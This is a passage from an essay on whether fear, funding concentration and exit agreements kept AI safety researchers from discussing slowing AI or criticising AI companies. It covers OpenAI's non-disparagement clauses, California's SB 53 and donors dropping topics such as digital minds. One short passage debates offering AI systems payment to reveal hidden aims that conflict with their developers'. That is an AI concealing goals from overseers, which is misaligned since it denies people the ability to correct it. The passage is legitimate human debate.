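The subject became respectable in stages. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience, and Stuart Russell, whose textbook most AI students had read, defended it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, restated parts of it as ordinary engineering problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase it wasn't told to avoid. Language models then improved quickly. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer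 scientists alive, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

According to the DeepMind commenter, supporting safety work eventually became a way to gain status there. So the stigma around a topic can fade considerably within a decade. Visible evidence and support from respected people both seem to help, but they came at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much either did alone.

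### Why the field dismissed slowing AI down

If you think AI might kill everyone, an obvious response is to try to stop people from building it, or at least slow them down. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed this idea without much thought. She joked that her colleagues were arrogant enough to try to build a perfectly good machine god, but thought it delusional to try to persuade people not to build a bad one.

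She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved a decent amount of thought before anyone rejected it. Parts of it already had support under other names. Many people thought they shouldn't speed AI up themselves, and some hoped to shift effort from dangerous research to safer research, or to coordinate a slowdown later. She rarely saw anyone considering how to slow AI down now and calling it that, though she warned that she had seen only her own part of a large community.

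Grace collected the reasons people gave her against slowing AI. Some thought a slowdown would mostly affect careful developers and let reckless ones get ahead. Others expected that regulators wouldn't understand the technology, or that safety research would be most useful just before dangerous systems arrived, so an earlier delay would achieve little. A person could hold any of these views without fearing how others would react.

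Grace also noticed motives that people would be less proud of. Some hoped AI would cure ageing in time to save them, which a delay might prevent. Others loved the intellectual project of building a mind, or disliked being on the same side as the Luddites. People were uncomfortable about obstructing someone else's work. The phrase "slow down AI" also made them think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the thought quickly. She agreed with another writer that the topic seemed to be under a "quasi-taboo", but said that the taboo still needed explaining.

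Several of these motives have nothing to do with social pressure. Someone who opposes a delay because she wants to live for a thousand years isn't censoring herself. The discomfort about conflict is closer to what the critics describe, because AI safety researchers and the people building more powerful AI were often friends. Some of them called campaigning for a slowdown "defecting", as if the two groups had agreed to cooperate. Yudkowsky worried that spreading fear of AI would alienate the leading labs.

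Grace thought this language was misleading. If the companies might retaliate, people should say "we might get punished", which is a prediction that someone could check. Saying "we shouldn't defect" instead makes silence sound like a moral duty. This can turn a strategic worry into a belief that people don't question. Once they think of a proposal as a betrayal, they may stop asking whether anyone would retaliate, or how badly.

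Scott Alexander explained in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* that he had written about the subject because every few weeks someone published an essay asking, without specifics, why nobody was trying to slow AI. That frequency is evidence against a real taboo, since it suggests the community wasn't suppressing the idea very effectively. But the people with the money and staff to develop the idea may still have neglected it.

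Alexander meant his essay as an overview of different opinions, but some readers treated it as an argument against slowing AI, and a few cited him as an authority until he asked them to stop. This fits Davis's complaint that people in this community absorb conclusions from famous writers, although Alexander hadn't reached the conclusion these readers attributed to him.

### Whether the arms-race argument justified the dismissal

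People who dismiss an idea because they honestly think it is hopeless should have beliefs that support that judgment. The simple games in Grace's essay let us check the most common argument, that slowing down means losing a race.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A developer who builds alone takes the other's 10 units, and if both build, neither gains anything. This is an ordinary arms race, in which you should build whatever your rival does. Now add a probability p that building destroys everything, in which case both developers lose 10 units and whoever built has also wasted 1. If your rival waits, the expected value of building is

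9 × (1 − p) − 11 × p = 9 − 20p

and the value of waiting is 0, so you should build only if p is below 45%. If your rival builds, you lose 10 by waiting, whether the rival wins or destroys you both. Building gives you

−1 × (1 − p) − 11 × p = −1 − 10p

which is better than −10 as long as p is below 90%. At a 50% risk, the example Grace uses, your expected results are:

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
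|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

You now want to do whatever your rival does. Racing is still your best response if your rival races, but you would both prefer that neither of you raced, and neither would gain by breaking an agreement to wait. Talking to your rival could therefore help a lot.

Grace says her numbers are made up, and that extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If each developer loses 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when p is below about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%. Someone who put the risk at 20% would then have good reason to look for a way to coordinate, and many people in the field put it at least that high.

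So the arms-race argument was too weak to justify dismissing the idea of slowing AI, at least for the pessimists. They could still have doubted that a dozen companies and two rival governments could reach an agreement and verify compliance. That is a serious objection, but it is a reason to research verification and treaties. Most of the community did not do that research, though it put great effort into technical problems that looked just as hard. Grace's strongest complaint was about this difference in ambition.

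None of this shows that they were afraid. People who are good at mathematics often prefer a mathematical problem to a diplomatic one. And if many of them had secretly favoured a slowdown, Grace should have found them quick to agree in private. Instead, over months of conversations, she heard many objections, and people tended to move towards her view as she argued with them. It seems more likely that they hadn't thought hard about the question than that they were hiding their answer, though the social discomfort may have been one reason they hadn't.

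### How slowing AI became discussable

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three weeks before Grace published her essay. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Russell. A week later, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt.

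One reader who later reviewed Grace's essay thought it had been very influential, and remembered slowing AI becoming a much more common goal around then. But many people had just concluded from ChatGPT that powerful AI was close, which made a slowdown seem more urgent, and millions of newly worried people made it seem more feasible. Kuran's theory of preference falsification would also predict such a sudden change, since each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do so. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what people privately believed in 2021, and nobody seems to have asked them.

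By July 2026 the idea had reached the industry's employees, with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone who works for an AI company has more to lose from such a letter than an essayist does, so the letter suggests either that the penalty for expressing the idea had fallen or that some employees had become worried enough to risk it.

The reader who praised Grace's essay had also begun to feel a different pressure, to repeat the beliefs of his allies. The arguments that won support for slowing AI were often about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, and he thought many of them would count against almost any new technology. He saw the value of allying with people who made them, but found it hard to do so without starting to repeat what they believed. Some doubts about a topic can become harder to express even as the topic becomes easy to discuss in public.

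People also disagree about whether those with influence are now free to act on the idea of slowing AI. Ngo claims nobody is psychologically capable of turning the groups around Constellation, a Berkeley research centre for AI safety, towards a strange and risky plan such as all-out campaigning for a pause. He blames their habit of judging each action by its small, immediate effect. One commenter replied that a leading figure there would stand outside OpenAI's offices with a placard if he thought it was right, and would persuade others to join him. Another thought Constellation was a good place to get useful feedback on an odd idea.

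### Early critics of the companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, promising to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Within days Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, which argued that giving everyone access to very powerful AI could be disastrous. In 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the organisation was adding to the danger it had promised to reduce.

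Ngo says there were very few other discussions of this kind before ChatGPT. He cites the comments on Hoffman's post and on a later post by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi as evidence that the community deeply resisted challenging powerful organisations. He thinks the community badly needed someone to keep making these points five or ten years ago. When a commenter suggested that such people go unnoticed, Ngo conceded that Hoffman was "basically this person" and that the wider community had paid him little attention.

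Neglect is weaker evidence of social pressure than punishment would be, because readers ignore most essays. Hoffman also had some admirers. Ngo says that a disproportionate number of the people he most respects had noticed Hoffman, and that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave some of Hoffman's collaborators money in recognition of their contributions.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, made a related criticism in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She described an AI organisation that said human-level AI would probably arrive within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, arguing that revealing them would help people build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor argued that predictions of early arrival attract funding, which gives organisations a reason to make them whether or not they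 are true.

In the comments, Alexander objected to calling something a scam when it might be an honest report of biased reasoning. His objection reflects a norm the community values, of assuming that people you disagree with are mistaken rather than dishonest. The norm keeps arguments civil and is often accurate, but it also makes it hard to say that someone's beliefs follow their interests, which was Taylor's point. Ngo now thinks this charity, combined with a fear of criticising powerful people, kept the community from openly acknowledging who was fooling themselves or lying.

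Taylor's essay is also a warning to critics that a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. She may have been right that the organisation had an incentive to say human-level AI would arrive within twenty years of 2019, and that outsiders couldn't check its reasons. But seven years later, the forecast looks quite reasonable.

### A downvote out of fear

While writing his history in 2026, Ngo reread Shimi's post and found that he had strong-downvoted it. On LessWrong, a strong vote from an established user counts as several ordinary votes and can make a post noticeably less visible. He thinks he did it because, when he first read the post, he "was scared" that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He was horrified by how sycophantic he had been.

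Ngo's vote is one of the few cases in which a named researcher connects fear to a particular act. But it is only one vote, and he isn't certain of his motive. The confession also supports his current argument, though it embarrasses him. He says he feared that his community would lose its influence over OpenAI, not that he would lose a friend or a job. The vote is therefore a clear example of reputational pressure, but weaker evidence that critics of OpenAI faced a personal penalty. It did harm Shimi slightly, however, and if other voters had similar motives, their fear helped make the criticism look less popular than it was.

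Ngo's larger claim is that alignment researchers helped start the race they feared. Researchers worried about safety, including Paul Christiano at OpenAI, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They hoped it would be a step towards supervising much more capable systems. It also made chatbots pleasant to use, and ChatGPT relied on it. WebGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that could browse the internet, attracted safety-minded staff partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest.

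Another justification was the compute overhang. If computer chips keep improving while AI research stops, someone who later restarts the research can use the unused hardware all at once, and AI may improve dangerously fast. Some people concluded it was safer to make progress early. Ngo remembers hearing Altman argue this in 2022 or 2023. He says he flinched from the possibility that Altman didn't mean it, and fully accepted that possibility only after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make much more hardware available.

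Christiano is Ngo's main example of public silence. Ngo could find no criticism of OpenAI that Christiano published while he worked there, though he understands that Christiano opposed part of the company's strategy internally. Ngo says that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better, and that not criticising your employer is normal. He objects to Christiano's silence because outsiders took Christiano's presence as a reason to trust OpenAI.

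This was misleading only if outsiders didn't know that he would have stayed silent anyway. Christiano's own test of integrity is to imagine that everyone will know you are the kind of person who makes a given choice. Ngo replies that the worst problems arise when people never criticise their employer, and others trust the employer because they don't know this. Davis's selectively reported coin flips raise the same problem.

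Silence seems to have left a false impression of Christiano's views too. *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, lists him among those who favoured aggressively scaling up OpenAI's early language models. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported that.

In the comments on *What just happened?*, a researcher who was on a neighbouring team at OpenAI remembers telling everyone involved with WebGPT that honesty was obviously a bad reason to build it. This suggests that people inside the company could disagree quite freely. If that experience was typical, the pressure mostly affected what employees said to outsiders.

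### Replies to Ngo

The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check. While reading about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have made the same ones. He agreed that he should change course if those choices had made the world worse, but thought Ngo had shown only that they sped up AI and had assumed that their safety benefits were close to zero. Marks also argued that starting with human feedback made scientific sense, because a researcher who skips the simple method can't tell whether a more complicated one works for the reasons she thinks it does.

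Marks said he writes about technical subjects he knows and avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for groups because he wants readers to take his words at face value, not as moves in a power struggle. That is a reason for restraint other than fear, though Ngo might call it a rationalisation. Marks wasn't noticeably timid. He wrote publicly that speeding up one's favourite AI developer is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and he warned people considering a job at an AI developer that its staff may give them selective evidence. He also said he publishes less than he used to, partly because his work involves Anthropic's confidential training methods and partly because he would sometimes have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race.

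Another commenter thought that honest disagreement explained more than self-deception. A person who expects AI systems to do most of the work of aligning their successors will be less worried about making AI more capable. She might join an AI company for that reason, and her opinions would look suspiciously convenient to anyone who didn't share her expectation. Ngo has no reliable way to distinguish her from someone who is deceiving herself. He proposes that people treat arguments from hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisations unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. One critic replied that such a strict norm would exclude too many plausible ways of doing good.

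Ngo changed his mind on some points. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even his team's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size and data. Commenters replied that the team had delayed it for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred this unwillingness from Amodei's role as senior author, and retracted the claim. He also learned that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the AI companies, had praised one of OpenAI's early papers on human feedback, and said this made him somewhat more inclined to think the research had been a reasonable bet. These corrections were possible because Ngo made his criticisms publicly. People accused only in private can't respond to the accusations, which may be just as wrong.

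Several commenters said that social penalties now often fall on people with ties to AI companies rather than on the companies' critics. One who organises private events said that having worked at an AI company, especially on making systems more capable, badly damaged a person's reputation in his circle. Another deliberately keeps her distance from anyone who works at one. A third told Ngo that his contrarian posts were earning him status and upvotes, and that he was probably more respected now than when he worked at OpenAI. Others thought that most of the field still valued a connection with the big companies. The penalty for criticising an AI company in 2026 therefore depends heavily on whose opinion the critic cares about.

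Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment group in Prague, said people get almost no credit for harm they decide not to do. In early 2023 his group discussed several ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write down intermediate steps. It chose not to publish them and worked on theory instead, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about the company, but Kulveit pointed out that someone with the foresight never to join would have had trouble getting noticed. Ngo agreed that his own money and prestige from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of his advice.

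If Kulveit is right, most of the field's best-known critics will be people who once worked for the companies they criticise, so it matters a great deal whether they could legally speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, that equity was worth more than everything else they owned.

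Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring. He said he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions and Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement clauses unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

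The agreement also forbade people to mention it, and this secrecy did further harm because outsiders could not allow for the missing criticism. Suppose ten people leave a company, six of them with serious concerns about it, and such an agreement silences five of the six. Outsiders hear one critic among ten and conclude that most of those who left were content.

These contracts formally prohibited criticism under financial penalty, so they need a different explanation from Ngo's downvote. They could silence people who had left OpenAI, but they can't explain why readers who never worked there responded coolly to Hoffman and Shimi, or why DeepMind's press office discouraged researchers from talking about extinction. The contracts could still have made the informal pressure worse by preventing testimony that might have convinced the community its critics had a point.

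Other companies had milder versions. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder said on LessWrong that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six signatories withheld their names, including all those who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly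 protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

California partly closed that gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, and from punishing them for doing so. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

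The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not help an engineer on another team who notices something alarming. It applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect a wider range of AI workers, and European rules protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

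These protections cover reports of a danger or a breach, but much of what Hoffman, Taylor and Ngo wrote was about strategy, incentives and self-deception. SB 53 does not protect an employee who says in a signed essay on LessWrong that her company's whole plan is a mistake.

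## Checking the money: topics funders left for reputational reasons

Alignment researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on donors, and no law like SB 53 stops donors from dropping subjects that embarrass them. How much this limits researchers depends on whether they can apply to another funder.

### How few donors there are

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated the figures on 1 November.

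| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six others together | 32 | 93 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. That number is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses, and the table counts some money twice because one funder gave it through another. It also omits what AI companies and governments spend on their own research.

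Coefficient reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), says in his annual letter that it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the total.

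The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may now be the second-largest donor. A critic of OpenAI might hesitate to ask the foundation for money, but it doesn't currently take applications for AI safety work.

A topic is less likely to go unfunded for reputational reasons when there are more donors. For example, if each donor has a 30% chance of finding a topic too embarrassing to support, the topic has a 30% chance of going unfunded with one donor. With five donors who decide independently, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Real donors talk to each other and read the same headlines, so the true chance with five would be somewhere in between.

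Applicants also have to guess what a dominant donor wants, and can guess wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient's AI grants, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he kept meeting rationalists and effective altruists with misconceptions about what his colleagues fund and why. A researcher who wrongly thinks a topic is unwelcome won't apply, so nobody can correct her.

### What Good Ventures left, and why

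In mid-2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. These areas accounted for less than 5% of its annual grants. Good Ventures said that working on so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It said of the grantees who lost support that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". The announcement didn't mention reputation or name any of the areas.

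Good Ventures also said that it didn't plan to expand into new causes for the time being. In his forum post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger gave the example of digital minds, such as advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether these could be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund this. A commenter on the post listed areas that Good Ventures was leaving, including wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing.

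Moskovitz answered questions in the comments on Berger's post, and eventually complained that readers kept reducing everything he said to a fear of bad publicity. He asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He had written that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame for why we’re focusing", and that energy, attention, stress and political influence were more limited than money. He described the areas he left as near the intersection of "low conviction + highest pain potential".

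By his own account, trouble alone wasn't enough to make him leave a cause. His political giving made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and carried on. Insect welfare involved little money, but after long thought he still wasn't convinced that it was a better cause than chicken or pig welfare, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

Reputation was still part of the reason. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, guessed that the couple wanted to avoid things that could damage their public image or were "weird" in other harmful ways. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, though he thought the harm fell on the whole movement. He wrote that work on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios" in which consciousness makes a machine dangerous. He later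 withdrew his agreement because he felt readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. But he also wrote of his grantees, "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise".

A shortage of time can't be the whole explanation, because Moskovitz could have saved time by giving a large sum to an independent group and letting it choose the grants. He had once suggested this himself, but he came to agree with his team that it was naive to expect critics not to blame him for choices he didn't control. In 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him, and a public explanation barely helped.

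Some of that blame would have come from him. He didn't want to learn that someone he loathed had been given a platform and then find that, in his words, "I paid for the platform". That is a moral objection, and he might have felt the same even if nobody else had found out.

One commenter pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned things Good Ventures still supported, such as work on the risk of human extinction from AI. If Moskovitz was trying to protect his reputation, he may therefore have cut the wrong areas. He agreed with the commenter that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

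### Habryka's account

Habryka thought the announcement misdescribed the policy. Good Ventures had said it was concentrating on fewer areas, and it was keeping AI safety. Lightcone worked on AI safety, yet Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer recommend grants to it. Habryka concluded from this, from an email he had received and from what he heard from others that Good Ventures was blacklisting particular methods, associations and conclusions.

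Moskovitz didn't really dispute this. He said they had first tried to be selective, but he couldn't tell from a proposal which grants he would later regret, so they had needed "broad strokes". Of the rationalist community he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm. He disliked what he saw as its habit of welcoming people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. Habryka replied that the community was very careful about whom it respected, but didn't dismiss someone's work on one topic because of their views on another.

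Habryka's argument that leaving unusual topics does harm resembles Alexander's parable about lightning. He argued that anyone who thinks seriously about a subject as complicated as AI risk will eventually reach a conclusion that other people shun, so a field that can't follow arguments that far will miss important things. He also thought that these topics had attracted other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz found this hard to believe because he had watched the movement become less and less appealing to other funders, but neither man offered data.

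Habryka is not a neutral witness, since he had lost money and told Moskovitz that he considered the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures "quite bad for the world". Yet Moskovitz accepted one of his main claims, writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He based this on Habryka's impression of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt. He said he hadn't intended the effect and promised to reduce it if he could. Berger had already warned that staff would face a higher bar for grants that used up Good Ventures' limited attention.

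In May 2025 Habryka repeated the accusation in a podcast. According to Timothy Telleen-Lawton's (2025) summary, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy has partly confirmed that the limits have drawbacks. Its appeal *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that other donors can support areas and organisations that Good Ventures is "not well-positioned to support", and gives this as one reason it can offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective. Open Philanthropy had an incentive to be optimistic about these numbers because it was seeking donations, but they imply that some good work went unfunded for reasons other than quality.

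Moskovitz has since resumed funding some of this work through other grant programmes. According to Manifund, he is providing $29 million of the $63 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside Tallinn. He is also one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka announced in July 2026, with a tentative $5 million for its first round. Its evaluators include Habryka, Yudkowsky, Alexander and Ngo. So whatever kept him from supporting the rationalists in 2024 no longer does, at least when other people help allocate the money.

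### Where research on AI consciousness went

Digital minds are the best topic for testing whether research stops when a donor refuses to fund it, because alignment researchers have their own reasons to care about the subject. For example, one commenter on Berger's post suggested paying AI systems to reveal that their aims conflict with ours. A foundation could hold the money and spend it as the AI wished. For this to work, researchers would need to know whether AI systems have preferences and what those preferences are.

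Another commenter doubted that an AI would accept such an offer, because its developers could more easily fake one than make a genuine one that the AI would believe, especially if they could alter its internal states. A third thought that most questions about digital minds could wait until after human-level AI, when we would be better at answering them. The first commenter replied that "after" might mean two years into a chaotic transition, with vast numbers of digital minds already running. If the third commenter is right, losing a few years of this research would not set alignment back much.

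Some researchers did lose money at first. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, a contributor said the change had probably cost the research group Rethink Priorities significant funding for digital sentience, though this estimate was speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments.

Other donors stepped in within a year. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, announced a Digital Sentience Consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic. The consortium offered research fellowships, career-transition fellowships and money for applied projects (*Digital sentience funding opportunities*, 2025). It attracted more good proposals than it could afford. Longview asked for about $2.5 million for projects it had already vetted on its page for a new *Digital Sentience Fund*. The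 Navigation Fund later handed its share of the work to the Astera Institute (Longview, *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*).

Good Ventures reversed itself in October 2025, when Berger wrote that it was now open to supporting work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some research on the long-term future. He didn't think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was already working with more donors. He gave no reason for the reversal, so we can't tell whether the subject had become less embarrassing or staff now had time for it.

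Longview opened another funding round in 2026, with a *Request for Proposals* (2026) covering the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems. The request describes the technical research Longview wants more specifically than the previous year's did, according to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026). By then the subject had reached people far outside the field. Pope Leo XIV discussed AI consciousness in his encyclical on artificial intelligence, according to the newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026).

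AI companies also took an interest. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, 22 of the 123 pages in the accompanying technical document were about whether the models might be moral patients. A company can study its own models more closely than outsiders can, but it also decides what outsiders may test, and a finding that its models can suffer would be costly to the company.

Research on digital minds therefore seems to have moved to other funders, and probably grown, after Good Ventures declined to support it. We would need to compare total spending before and after 2024 to be certain. The research might also have grown faster with Good Ventures' help, and people who needed a salary in the meantime may have gone into something else. Still, we wouldn't expect the research to have continued this way if one donor's concern for its reputation could keep a question off limits for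 long. It helped that Moskovitz said he wanted others to pay for the work.

### Democratising Risk

The dispute over *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, concerns fear of donors rather than anything a donor did. Cremer and Kemp argued that existing ways of studying existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, weren't yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Existential risk research overlaps with alignment and shares many of its donors. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which draws on longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism, and which they considered by far the most influential in the field.

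In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how people reacted to drafts of the paper. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. Many were helpful. Others, often senior scholars, told them privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending donors. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Several people thanked them for saying what they wouldn't dare to say themselves, and asked not to be named.

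She added that they didn't know whether the warnings about money were justified. Funders quickly said they weren't. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, offered to find money for people who wanted to criticise its ideas in depth. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that such criticism "wouldn’t count as a black mark" in his decisions. Someone else wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn’t speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants, said he was interested in paying for critiques.

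The episode is good evidence that people expected a penalty and acted on that expectation, but much weaker evidence that any funder would have imposed one. As with the psychology professors in Clark's survey, the fear may have been greater than the danger. Still, a promise like this is easy for a funder to make, and a critic whose application fails can't readily tell whether the funder kept it. A pseudonymous essay, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), argued that such promises were hard to trust when grantmakers had similar backgrounds and few deep critiques received money. But few people may have submitted deep critiques for funding, especially if they believed the warnings.

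Some readers simply thought the paper was weak. One called it poorly argued because it tried to cover too much and cited disputed claims as if they were settled. He noted that it dismissed differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without presenting the case for it. He also asked what "tried to prevent" publication had meant in practice, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined.

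Cremer responded to this sort of criticism by saying that reviewers had demanded far more evidence for democracy than the field had ever demanded for differential technological development. She also observed that reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism tended to write more negative reviews. Loyalty could explain this, but people who identify with a movement also tend to agree with its ideas, so these reviewers had more to disagree with in the paper.

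### Choosing grants and censoring research

Funders must turn down most proposals, and readers of Cremer's post argued about when this becomes censorship. One wrote that a Christian foundation can surely require its grantees to accept the Bible, and that an animal rights group can prefer applicants who care about animals. Another said that declining to promote an idea is different from suppressing it, and that someone who keeps making bad arguments should eventually lose funding.

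A third replied that a starting assumption can slowly turn into a required conclusion. A funder might begin by asking only that researchers care about animals. If it reviews their work every year, it may end up favouring those who share its view that better farms are preferable to no farms, and the researchers would notice whose funding was renewed.

The comparison with a Christian foundation is also weaker because AI safety funding is so concentrated. A theologian rejected by one foundation can try hundreds of churches and universities, but an AI safety researcher rejected by Coefficient in 2025 lost access to most of the money in Manifund's table. Good Ventures has every right to spend its money as it likes, as Habryka told Moskovitz, but its choices could still make the field worse at its work.

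We can tell a judgment of merit from fear of association by asking whether the funder would be pleased if somebody else paid. Someone who thinks research is worthless or harmful wouldn't want another donor to waste money on it. Moskovitz wrote that he was "explicitly pro-funding by others", which suggests that he didn't think the areas he left were bad. A funder who is short of time should be happy to delegate the decision, and one who fears publicity should be willing to give anonymously. If neither would help, the objection is probably moral. Lack of time and fear of publicity both seem to apply to Moskovitz.

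The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes these judgments easier to tell apart, because evaluators recommend grants before the donors pay. In October 2026 it withdrew a recommendation to fund John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, saying it had learned of public statements he had made that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had already paid him a smaller grant. In the passage Manifund quotes, the fund gave his statements as its reason, rather than a new assessment of his research. This is direct evidence for the first step of the critics' claim, though whether the penalty was fair depends on what he said.

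Earlier that year, confusion and a backlash from some evaluators had kept the fund from processing certain applications they had recommended. Its organisers had also said they didn't want to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

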